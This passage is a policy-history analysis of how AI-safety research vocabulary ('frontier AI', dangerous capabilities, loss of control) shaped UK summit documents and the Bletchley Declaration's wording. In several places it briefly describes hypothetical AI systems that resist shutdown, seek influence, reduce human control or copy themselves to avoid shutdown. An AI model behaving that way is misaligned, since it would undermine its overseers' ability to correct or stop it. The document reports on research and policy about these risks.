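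The 2023 papers drew directly on this work. Shevlane and colleagues cited the research on off switches and power-seeking when they listed what evaluators should look for, such as a model that resists shutdown. Anderljung and colleagues recommended tests of "controllability", meaning how reliably a model does what its user or developer intends. This definition treats control and alignment with human intent as almost the same thing, as does the Bletchley phrase "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Researchers had used such language for years, so the resemblance does not identify one paper as the source, but it does make it unlikely that officials arrived at the phrase without any help from this field.

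In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. An article in Scientific American described the signatories as "hundreds of industry leaders". They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but also Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Bengio and Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. The statement doesn't mention control, the frontier or thresholds, so it cannot be the source of those three terms, but it could have influenced what a summit would be about.

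It is hard to say how many other AI researchers shared the signatories' concern. Shevlane and colleagues cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of the researchers who responded thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. That is a large minority for such an extreme claim.

### Thresholds

The idea of a capability threshold was not yet fully developed in the summer of 2023. Shevlane and colleagues used the word when discussing a side effect of testing. If companies shared their results with one another, rivals might learn that they were behind and cut corners to catch up. The paper suggested that a company might report only when a model had passed "certain dangerous capability thresholds", which it could set high enough to reveal little. Passing such a threshold would only trigger a report.

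The paper makes the link to safeguards elsewhere, without using the word. It recommends that developers delay or pause training if test results are sufficiently worrying. It also recommends treating a model as highly dangerous if it could cause extreme harm when misused or when acting on bad aims of its own, and requiring very strong protections before its release. Together these passages describe a capability threshold, but the paper sets no level for any of its nine capabilities. Companies began to publish policies with defined thresholds that September.

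Anderljung and colleagues came closer to a risk threshold. They wanted the results of a risk assessment to decide whether and how a company released a model, with options ranging from no restrictions to no release. They added that licences might be warranted once models could pose risks "above a high threshold of severity". Risk also depends on likelihood, but they gave no figure for how likely the harm would have to be. They also argued that a capability is dangerous only if access to the model makes harm significantly more likely than it was without the model. If anyone can already find the instructions for a certain weapon, a model that repeats them adds little risk.

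The only precise number in their argument was a computing threshold. They suggested that regulators could begin with models that took more than about 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, perhaps more than any model had taken up to then. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, noted that a US executive order used the same figure. A shared number is usually better evidence of borrowing than a shared phrase. But 10<sup>26</sup> is a round number just above what the largest models of the time had used, so officials could have chosen it independently.

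The testing behind these proposals already had broad support among the people closest to them. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, surveyed 51 experts from universities, civil society and companies trying to build AI with human-level general abilities. According to Anderljung and colleagues, 98% of them agreed at least somewhat that such companies should test for dangerous capabilities. The researchers picked leading figures as respondents, so the survey is poor evidence about AI scientists in general. But it suggests that by mid-2023 an official who consulted almost anyone in this circle would have heard about testing for dangerous capabilities.

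### Who wrote the papers

The May paper had 21 authors, and 13 of them worked for AI companies (ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic). Four were at universities, including Bengio in Montreal, and the other four worked for nonprofit research groups. The July paper had 24 authors. Eight named an AI company as an affiliation, and a ninth, at Harvard, had done the work as a contractor for OpenAI. The others came from universities, think tanks and a law firm.

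These totals understate OpenAI's part in the July paper. The paper credits three authors with significant contributions that included writing: Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, who worked at OpenAI. OpenAI also published the paper on its website. The paper states that not all its authors endorse every claim, and that their employers do not necessarily endorse any.

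The two papers share seven authors, and each paper's acknowledgements include several of the other's authors. GovAI began in 2018 inside the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and became independent in 2021. The two papers are therefore weaker evidence of agreement among scientists than 45 names would suggest. They look more like the work of one network with members in companies, universities and think tanks, which is close to Haas's idea of an epistemic community.

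Both papers count as scientist input here, because researchers wrote them as research. But their conclusions were also acceptable to the largest companies involved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate for a licensing system in May, and two months later his employees helped to write a paper that considered one. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that licences can protect established firms from new competitors, and wrote that regulators should actively counter this effect. They also wrote that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, which a trade body would not usually argue. Even so, the company and the researchers wanted much the same thing, so finding their vocabulary in a government text does not show which of them officials were listening to.

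### Is "frontier AI" an industry term?

Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe, an academic who works on responsible AI, complained that the government had let the industry set the agenda and that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Nerlich records that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, replied that the first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, which had a few co-authors from OpenAI but many more from elsewhere. Stilgoe was wrong about the coinage, since the phrase is at least five years older. He was closer to the truth about the definition, because the OpenAI co-authors did much of the writing, though Shevlane and colleagues had offered a looser definition in May.

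Researchers had many other terms to choose from. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* found 69 terms for advanced AI systems. Anderljung and colleagues avoided "general-purpose AI" because the European Union was using it more broadly in its AI Act. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 post on a forum popular with people who work on extreme risks, compared several terms by the impression they would make on officials. It noted in favour of "frontier" that the word had gone down well in Washington, as in President Kennedy's "New Frontier". The arguments against it were that one person associated it with colonialism and that, now that the companies had adopted it, using it might seem sympathetic to industry. The author's default was "advanced AI". The post is an unusually frank record of researchers choosing words with governments in mind,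 as one would expect if they were trying to influence policy.

Other critics object mainly to what the term leaves out. Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh argued in a 2024 article that people should reject it. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) summarises the case against "frontier AI" as being that it turns attention to hypothetical disasters when AI is already doing real harm. The Scientific American article listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care among the present harms. In *Talking existential risk into being*, Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024) extended the criticism to the whole discussion of extinction, which they analysed as part of the hype around AI. Schuett mentioned Helfrich's criticism in one sentence and kept using the term.

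Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems and that rules for frontier AI should add to those measures. They thought many of their proposed standards would also suit existing models. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar gave a more general defence, arguing that people can responsibly think ahead about frontier systems if they admit how little they know and keep to futures they can make sense of with present knowledge.

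These replies show that the subject is legitimate, but they don't quite answer the complaint about attention. A researcher can want both problems solved and still help bring about a summit that deals mainly with one of them. Whether that happened depends on what officials did with the term, which can't be determined from the papers. The critics' case is stronger against the July definition than against the May one, because the July definition is built around harms that had not yet occurred.

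The term has also drawn criticism for its vagueness. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) objected that "frontier" had no consistent definition in terms of a model's size or computing power, and that smaller models can be just as capable in narrow but risky areas. Later writers mostly abandoned fixed thresholds. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no threshold for computing power and a boundary that changes with the technology. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, defines frontier models as the most advanced and capable at a given time. That is much closer to the Forum's definition of July 2023 than to the one Anderljung and colleagues had published three weeks earlier.

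## How the terms reached the British government, June to October 2023

In April 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a unit called the Foundation Model Taskforce. At least half of its purpose was industrial. Carter, in *Chair of UK Gov's Foundation Model Taskforce Announced*, described the money as paying for "sovereign capabilities" in foundation models and supporting safety research. Seven months later the government hosted a summit on the misuse of AI and loss of control over it. Officials, advisers and company heads published enough in between to date most of the steps that led to the summit, but few of their drafts or emails are public.

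### The subject changes in May and June

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". According to Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI*, Sunak had never publicly acknowledged such a threat before, and his government had been mostly positive about AI. The word "frontier" appears in the statement only in the phrase "the next technological frontier", where it has its old, loose sense.

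Two weeks later, on a visit to Washington, Sunak announced the summit. In its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government promised measures against "the most significant risks from AI". Reuters reported in *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (Inquirer, 2023) that the summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". "Frontier" describes a kind of AI system there, as it does in the May paper by Shevlane and colleagues. Anderljung and colleagues published their paper a month after the announcement, so officials did not get the word from the published version. They could have read the May paper or a manuscript of the later one, or heard the word from the company heads, but the word alone doesn't show which.

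ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) connected the summit's announcement with the one-sentence statement on extinction that hundreds of scientists and executives had signed. Sunak had already discussed existential threats with the company heads six days before the Center for AI Safety published the statement on 30 May, so the statement did not introduce him to the subject. The signatures may still have made a summit easier to announce.

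Nitarshan Rajkumar, who paused a PhD in April to join the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), may also have influenced Sunak before 24 May. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called him the only frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 people and credited him with having "materially influenced" the government's investments in safety. The report was partly a recruitment advertisement ("We need more Nitarshans!"), so its praise may be generous, although a unit that wanted to look important would more naturally have credited a famous professor. The Government Office for Science (2023), which advises ministers, had also begun consulting experts in April. It eventually heard from more than 50, "often with unreasonable deadlines", but did not record what any of them said in the first weeks.

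The company heads are still the simplest explanation for the change of tone on 24 May, because the new language appeared in a statement they and Sunak had agreed that day. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had been research scientists, but they came to Downing Street on behalf of their companies, so their part was closer to lobbying than to input from scientists.

### Hogarth's Taskforce

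On 18 June the government announced Ian Hogarth as the Taskforce's chair. He was an investor who had founded the concert website Songkick and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. The government's press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, still referred to "foundation models" and to seizing their opportunities. Hogarth had written more bluntly in the Financial Times that the race towards "God-like" AI had to slow down. *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, quoted his public appeal to safety researchers, in which he said, "We have £100m to spend on AI safety". In April the money had also been meant for building British models.

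Sunak had already discussed existential threats and announced the summit when he chose Hogarth, whose views on the subject were in print, as chair. It is more likely that Sunak chose Hogarth for those views than that Hogarth persuaded him of them. Hogarth cannot have caused the decision to hold a summit, but he and the people he hired may have influenced the terms it used.

The Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. In a statement to the UK Parliament that month, ministers said the name acknowledged its role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI". The progress report gave the same reason, adding that companies would be "marking their own homework" unless a neutral body tested their models. It also listed the new recruits. The table below lists most of the people who could have carried researchers' terms into the summit documents, with the date by which each was in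 post.

| Person | Role in 2023 | Background | In post by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | researcher at DSIT | paused a PhD to join | April |
| Ian Hogarth | chair of the Taskforce | technology investor | June |
| Matt Clifford | Sunak's joint representative for the summit; vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board | co-founder of the investor Entrepreneur First; chair of ARIA, a government research funder | early September |
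| Jonathan Black | Sunak's other representative for the summit | senior official who had prepared G7 and G20 summits | early September |
| Ollie Ilott | director of the Taskforce | ran the prime minister's domestic private office | 7 September |
| Yoshua Bengio | advisory board | professor in Montreal, Turing Award winner | 7 September |
| Paul Christiano | advisory board | co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), formerly at OpenAI | 7 September |
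| Yarin Gal | research director | machine learning professor at Oxford | 7 September |
| David Krueger | helped to plan the research programme | assistant professor at Cambridge, working on alignment | 7 September |

The advisory board had seven initial members. Only Bengio and Christiano were AI researchers. Three came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The other two were Clifford and a family doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard. Security officials could worry about cyberattacks or biological weapons without reading a research paper, so their presence is a good alternative explanation for the summit's interest in misuse. It is a much weaker explanation for the interest in loss of control, which was the AI researchers' subject.

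The Taskforce drew heavily on researchers from organisations that work mainly on extreme risks. Its staff included people from the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and it named ARC Evals, the testing team at Christiano's organisation, as a partner. The exceptions included the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit whose founders came to develop tests of models' social effects, and Trail of Bits, a security firm that worked on cyber risk. But a civil servant who asked the Taskforce's researchers whether loss of control was a serious danger would mostly have been told that it was.

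### Two definitions of frontier AI

The new name came with a definition, quoted by UKTN (2023), of frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". Two months earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had defined them as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks ...". The government's version closely paraphrases theirs and adds "global security". Unlike the "frontier systems" of June, this wording is so long and unusual that the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Somebody in government almost certainly used the July paper or something based on it.

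That is strong evidence of uptake, but it cannot separate the researchers from OpenAI, given the company's part in the July paper.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a short introduction to the meeting, drops danger from the definition of frontier AI. It describes frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can perform many tasks and "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced models. The signatories adopted almost the same wording at Bletchley. The government first published the introduction on 25 September and revised it as late as 31 October, so it may have added the new definition in a revision. Officials were using the definition by 25 October at the latest.

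The second definition looks like company wording corrected by an official. The Frontier Model Forum had written of models that "can perform a wide variety of tasks", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, and the introduction uses exactly that phrase. Together with the similar wording about the most advanced models, this makes borrowing from the Forum more likely than the resemblance in the Bletchley text alone would suggest. Officials more or less admitted borrowing when they wrote that their definition built on those of "various civil society and corporate actors", with no mention of universities. They had little to gain from inventing a corporate source, since critics were already complaining that industry had set the agenda.

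The correction added the word "match" to the Forum's definition, which, read literally, covered only models better than any that existed. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had objected in July that "frontier model" was a "moving-target term" that let existing models escape regulation. With the added word, the best models on sale count as frontier AI, and officials later named those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. A company that wanted to keep its current products out of the discussion would not have asked for that word. It could have come from the May paper, which included models close to the best existing ones.

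Nobody has explained publicly why the first definition disappeared, but it could exclude even well-known models. The Gradient Institute (2023), a research body that sent the summit its recommendations, used a definition based on public safety and concluded that even the paid version of ChatGPT did not qualify. The government was about to invite companies to discuss frontier AI, and to test their models, which would have been difficult if none of the models belonged to the category. That difficulty seems to me a sufficient reason for the change, but companies may also have asked for it, since Clifford and Black began talks with "leading frontier AI organisations" and foreign governments early that month.

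### Misuse and loss of control

The introduction also set the summit's focus on two categories of risk. The first was misuse, such as AI helping somebody carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. The second was "loss of control risks", which officials linked to advanced AI that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions". An October copy of the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on the website of the Center for Human-Compatible AI has the same wording, so it was not a last-minute revision.

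Shevlane and colleagues had made the same division in May, between a model that somebody misuses and one that acts on bad aims of its own. The division is an obvious one, so the match alone is weak evidence. The officials' description of the second risk is stronger evidence, because they explained control in terms of alignment, as researchers in this field do. A civil servant starting from scratch would more likely have written about machines that go wrong or that nobody can switch off. The negotiators at Bletchley later combined the same two ideas, which the British government had published together weeks before.

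Outside researchers had little opportunity to change this scope. The government arranged four official events before the summit, with the Alan Turing Institute on 11 October, the British Academy on the 12th, the trade body techUK on the 17th and the Royal Society on the 25th. It promised that the results would "feed directly into the summit planning". All four took place after the introduction was published, so a scientist at the Royal Society event might have affected the summit's agenda or later research, but not its subject.

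### The discussion paper and its reviewers

On 25 October, a week before the summit, DSIT published *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks* (2023). It was the longest of the preparatory documents and the closest to a research review. It appeared with a study of future scenarios from the Government Office for Science and a security assessment that drew on intelligence, both listed in the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

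Eight outside experts reviewed the discussion paper. Bengio and Christiano already advised the Taskforce. The others were Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, William Isaac of Google DeepMind, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, Alexander Babuta of the Alan Turing Institute and John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York. Narayanan is a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI, and Solaiman had written on AI's social effects. So officials consulted people who disagreed with the Taskforce's circle, but only after setting the summit's scope. The department said that the panel "only provided comments", and that the paper represented neither the panel's views nor government policy.

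The paper dealt with loss of control in much more detail than the introduction did, and described two ways it could happen. People might hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or better at them, until taking control back became too difficult. Or AI systems might "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The second would require a system with both the disposition to act that way and the ability to overcome countermeasures. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended testing models for both.

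The footnotes to this part mostly cite the research described in the previous section. Officials cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the claim that many unintended goals are easier to reach with less human control, and Richard Ngo and colleagues for the difficulty of training a model to have the intended goals. They cited Hinton, Bengio and the statement on extinction to show that many experts were concerned. For the opposite view, that the danger is very unlikely or a distraction, their only source was a Scientific American article, cited twice. In the text, which is fairer than the notes, officials called loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and acknowledged that many researchers, possibly most, did not expect AI to match human abilities in general within twenty years.

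The phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" is the best evidence from these months that particular researchers supplied wording to the government. ARC Evals used it for a model's ability to survive, copy itself and adjust to obstacles without help. The Taskforce quoted the phrase in September, when it named ARC Evals as a partner. In October the discussion paper listed it as one of three abilities that could lead to loss of control, and cited ARC Evals' own tests in a footnote. Christiano was among the paper's reviewers. The phrase was rare, ARC Evals used it before the government did, and no other explanation fits as well. AI companies had no obvious reason to want it, although OpenAI and Anthropic had let ARC Evals test their models. The phrase did not appear in the Bletchley Declaration.

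Officials cited work by three other reviewers, Solaiman, Hooker and Narayanan, in the section on "societal harms", such as bias and false information. It is the first of three sections on individual risks, before misuse and loss of control, although a month earlier the government had said that other forums should deal with such harms. The reviewers may have asked for the section or suggested the sources, or officials may have chosen reviewers whose work they had already used. A draft from before the review would settle this, but none is public.

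Neither the introduction nor the discussion paper proposed capability thresholds. Officials had taken up the idea of testing for dangerous capabilities, and the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote in its second progress report that independent assessors should test models before and after release. But officials had not yet proposed in these documents what a company should do if a model failed these tests.

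### What Britain wanted

The government had its own reasons to hold a summit. Sunak described Britain as a "global leader in AI" when he announced it, and Verdict's *UK to host world summit on AI* reported that he pushed back against questions about why the United States would listen to a "mid-sized" country. Britain had left the European Union and had no vote on the AI Act the Union was negotiating, so it needed its own meeting if it wanted influence over international rules. By August the summit was a diplomatic project as well as a scientific one. DSIT, Downing Street and the Foreign Office jointly issued the release that gave its dates, *UK to host world first summit on artificial intelligence safety in November* (2023).

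The government also had investment to consider. In its June press release, it presented the summit alongside news that global companies were expanding their AI work in Britain. It quoted Hassabis, whose company has its headquarters in London, welcoming the summit. Because the government was courting these companies, it had reason to choose a subject that their heads were willing to discuss, and they had just told Sunak that they would work with him on this one.

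The introduction contains the best evidence for a third motive. Officials wrote that misinformation, bias and mass automation were "best addressed by the existing international processes", and named the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. They wanted the summit to be "complementary and not duplicative". This was partly an answer to critics who thought the agenda too narrow, and officials may have found the argument after choosing the subject, but it was true. Several organisations were already working on the other harms and none was holding a summit on extreme risks, so a host looking for a role in AI diplomacy that no one else had filled would have found one there.

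These motives explain the summit better than they explain its vocabulary. A country that wanted standing and investment could have drawn the same executives to a meeting on AI in medicine, for example. Someone had to make extreme risk seem real and urgent enough to justify a summit. Sunak plainly came to share that view, or at least to promote it. On 19 October Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that, while the first drafts of the declaration were circulating, he was asking other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". He could have limited the subject to misuse, which his security officials already understood and other governments would have accepted more easily.

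### The reporting on advisers' ties

From September, journalists argued that the advisers had financial and personal reasons for what they recommended. Laurie Clarke of Politico wrote that "Silicon Valley doomers" were shaping Sunak's plans. The Citizens, a campaigning group of journalists, made the most detailed attack in a dossier and in Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), published on 30 October, two days before the summit. Much of the attack concerned effective altruism, a movement that urges people to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, had paid for a good deal of research on extreme risks from AI.

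The Citizens reported that Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022. Bengio's institute in Montreal, Mila, had received $4.5 million from Google over three years from 2016, $4 million over three years from 2020 and $1.5 million in 2022. Krueger had received about $2.3 million from bodies linked to effective altruism, though The Citizens did not say how much of this was research funding. When Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, Christiano worked for OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a home with its executive director. Open Philanthropy had disclosed Christiano's connections in a section on relationships in its own account of the grant, which The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) links to.

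DSIT did not answer The Citizens' questions, including one about whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The Taskforce had promised only that appointments would follow the department's normal rules on conflicts of interest. Hogarth's interests are better documented. According to the UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he had held shares in Anthropic, Stability AI and two AI safety companies, Conjecture and Lakera. He sold all but the Stability AI shares, at prices fixed to June 2023 so that he could not profit from anything that happened after he became chair, and arranged to receive no gain from Stability AI. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had an interest in. These arrangements deal with the charge that he could have made money from the job, but not with the suspicion that, as an investor in AI safety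 companies, he already believed AI was dangerous.

Some of the reported ties could explain more than others. Google's money is an unconvincing explanation for Bengio's advice, since he was publicly calling for stronger governance of AI and more spending on protecting people from it. Clifford's connection with DeepMind's founders matters more to the wording, because he was talking to the companies and to other governments at the same time. If the Forum's definition reached the introduction through one person, he is an obvious candidate, but no published document shows that he passed it on. The funding from effective altruists is the strongest part of the reporting. It shows that several of the government's advisers belonged to the same network before they arrived, so their agreement was weak evidence that scientists in general agreed, but it does not show that anybody wrote a sentence for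 money.

### What the participants said later

Most of the later accounts come from people who organised the summit or campaigned against its agenda. In a statement a week after the summit, ministers told the UK Parliament that the discussion paper and demonstrations by the Taskforce had informed the guests' view of the most pressing risks. Ministers had paid for both and wanted to show that the money had achieved something. Misuse and loss of control had also been the official scope since September, so the guests were unlikely to settle on other risks. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, a government interview after the summit, Clifford repeated the official definition and the same two risks almost word for word, without describing where they came from. When the UK government put Bengio in charge of the international science report, he became adviser, reviewer and author within a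 few months, which gave both him and ministers a reason to present the process as scientific.

Critics agreed with Hogarth that researchers had changed government policy, but blamed them for it where he had praised them. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that campaigns against the power of technology companies, wrote in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that concerns about existential risk took centre stage in 2023 and often pushed aside the material harms of corporate AI. It cited Clarke's Politico article. Agreement between opponents usually makes a claim more credible, but both sides had reasons to exaggerate, since Hogarth needed recruits who thought they could make a difference and the critics needed someone to blame.

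## Negotiating the Bletchley Declaration, October 2023

By October 2023 the British government had chosen a subject and vocabulary for its summit, but it still needed other governments to sign the declaration. The best public evidence from the negotiations is a draft dated 16 October. Milligan and Deutsch saw the draft and quoted several sentences from it for Bloomberg, reporting that Sunak wanted other countries to accept the words "catastrophic harm". The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, printed the same sentences but credited Bloomberg with seeing the draft, so its report is not independent evidence.

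Comparing the draft with the final text has limits. Bloomberg published only extracts of the draft, so a clause that looks new in the final text may already have been in it. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the government was close to a final version, so the draft may not have been the first, and some of its wording may already have been a compromise.

### What changed after 16 October

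| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Rank of misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks arise from" | "Substantial risks may arise from" |
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
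| Source of harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Specialised systems | "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| Developers' responsibility | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
| What developers should monitor | "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |
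| Testing | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| General principle | "For the common good, AI must be" | "for the good of all, AI should be" |
| The frontier | "the 'frontier' of general-purpose AI", with no definition in the same sentence | "the 'frontier' of AI", followed by a definition |

The most consistent change was the removal of the word "dangerous", which occurs four times in the passages that Bloomberg quoted and nowhere in the declaration that the UK government published. Because the change was not limited to one sentence, somebody probably objected to the word itself.

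"Dangerous capabilities" was the researchers' term. Shevlane and colleagues had used it in May for abilities such as cyberattack and help with weapons, and Anderljung and colleagues had built their definition of frontier AI on it. The replacement is broader. Recruitment software that discriminates against women has a capability that causes harm, but few researchers in this field would call it a dangerous capability. Governments that wanted the summit to deal with everyday harms had a reason to prefer the broader wording, and so did any company that did not want a declaration to call its product dangerous. Bloomberg reported that the draft had gone to "attendees", and the roughly 100 people due to attend included business executives, so companies may have seen it.

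"Catastrophic" stayed in the text, although it is the stronger word. The negotiators seem to have moved "significant" from the harm to the capabilities and then called the harm "serious" instead, which did not weaken the warning. Sunak was asking for "catastrophic" in particular, and a host can usually protect a phrase or two. The other governments also conceded little, since they accepted only that there was "potential" for such harm and that they should study it. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, suggested that "nebulous long-term risks" might unite 27 countries more easily than harms about which they already disagreed. Their explanation fits the text well, even though Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton who had just joined the United Nations' new advisory body on AI, and Ray wanted later summits to give more room to present harms.

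The sentence on control changed most. The October draft described misuse and issues of control as the most significant risks at the frontier, while the final text drops that ranking and says only that these risks "may" arise. The draft also described AI systems that try to gain influence at people's expense. The final phrase, "unintended issues of control", does not mention such systems. It could cover a model that copies itself to avoid a shutdown, but also a model that misreads an instruction, or a ministry that has handed over so many decisions to software that it cannot take them back. A government could therefore agree to this wording without accepting that an AI system would ever pursue goals of its own.

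The replacement, however, uses a research term, "alignment with human intent", and the British introduction to the summit had already explained control in terms of alignment. A delegation that found the original sentence too speculative would have had little reason to suggest more specialist vocabulary. Most likely, one or more governments wanted the sentence about influence removed, or British officials expected that they would, and those officials wrote the replacement from phrases they already had.

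The word "frontier" stayed in the declaration throughout the negotiations and appears eight times in the final text. The negotiators also added a definition almost the same as the one in the British introduction. The draft had mentioned the frontier of general-purpose AI and specialised systems without explaining either. Somebody may have asked what the word meant, and the host may have offered a definition it already had. If so, the definition, which resembles the companies' wording, was added in the last days as a clarification, not because a company asked for it.

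Other changes are routine. "Must" became "should", and "clear" evaluation metrics became "appropriate" ones, which leaves each government to decide what is appropriate.

### Where the control sentence came from

Officials used the deleted words again nine days later, in a discussion paper the British government published on 25 October. Rappler, a Philippine news site, quoted the paper's passage on AI systems that may "actively seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" in its report on the summit. Ten consecutive words match the draft declaration, which rules out coincidence. The match does not yet show whether scientists influenced the wording, because the same government wrote both documents. Eight reviewers had commented on the paper before it was published, so a version must have existed earlier, and officials could have copied the sentence in either direction.

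DSIT's discussion paper described two routes to loss of control, and the declaration's drafters adopted only the second, in which AI systems "might actively reduce human control". This route was the more disputed and depended more on the work of AI safety researchers. The first, in which organisations rely too heavily on software, is easy to foresee without that work. The claim that a system might try to gain influence comes from a line of argument that includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2021 proof about optimal policies and power, and Shevlane and colleagues' advice to test whether models resist shutdown. British officials would probably not have written this claim into the declaration without that research.

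It is harder to identify the researcher. Most of the technical literature uses "power" rather than "influence", but Christiano's 2019 online essay *What Failure Looks Like* warned that training could produce systems that seek influence. He had joined the Taskforce's advisory board by September 2023 and reviewed the discussion paper. That makes him a plausible source, but the word is weak evidence, because a civil servant who wanted to paraphrase "power-seeking" without sounding melodramatic might well have chosen "influence" without reading him.

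Researchers therefore had access to the drafters, and by mid-October a draft of the declaration stated their idea more explicitly than the published version does. Someone who read only the published version would not know this, and would underestimate how far the researchers had got.

### The October timetable

A second document that Bloomberg saw gave Wednesday 25 October as the target for final wording, and officials seem to have met it. The Austrian parliament's public register of the EU papers it receives lists the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States' positions* (2023) under that date, with a full title that ends "Final version of the communiqué". The document is marked "LIMITE", which restricts its circulation.

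The member states then had to agree before the European Commission could endorse the text for the Union. The register lists the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the communiqué of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) on the agenda of the member states' ambassadors for Friday 27 October. The ambassadors chose a vote by correspondence, which the secretariat opened the same day with the Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023). The vote closed at 17.00 on Monday 30 October, and the Council recorded that all delegations had voted in favour. It covered both the text and the Commission's conduct of the negotiations, which had already ended.

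Six member states were also at the summit in their own right: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The other 21 had only the Commission to negotiate for them, and after Wednesday 25 October they could only accept the text or hold it up. Anyone who wanted to change a sentence after that would have had to persuade the British government to reopen the text while the Union was approving it. That was not impossible, since one sentence of the Paris statement changed after the Council's vote, but it would have taken a government with a strong reason.

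The declaration came out on 1 November, near the start of the summit. The Washington Post's *Global Adversaries and Allies Reach First Agreement on Containing AI Risks* (2023) presented the early release as a sign that leaders had reached the limit of their cooperation beforehand. The Council's papers fit that reading, but they also make the release look ordinary, because the text had been ready for a week. Delegates' discussions at Bletchley Park came too late to affect the wording.

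The changes in the table therefore almost certainly date from the nine days between 16 and 25 October.

### Wording that governments had already agreed

Many clauses in the declaration have nothing to do with AI research, and some have a clear source. The signatories wrote that countries should consider "a pro-innovation and proportionate governance and regulatory approach that maximises the benefits" of AI and takes its risks into account. This looks like a British contribution, since Britain had titled its March 2023 policy paper "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" and Sunak was arguing against a rush to regulate.

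But the G20 leaders had agreed nearly the same sentence in New Delhi in September. As quoted in Deccan Herald's *G20 leaders call for global governance for AI*, they promised a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that would make the most of AI's benefits while allowing for its risks. The Bletchley negotiators added "proportionate" and weakened the promise to something countries "should consider". Britain belongs to the G20 and may have suggested the phrase there too, but by October the G20 had already agreed to it at a meeting chaired by India.

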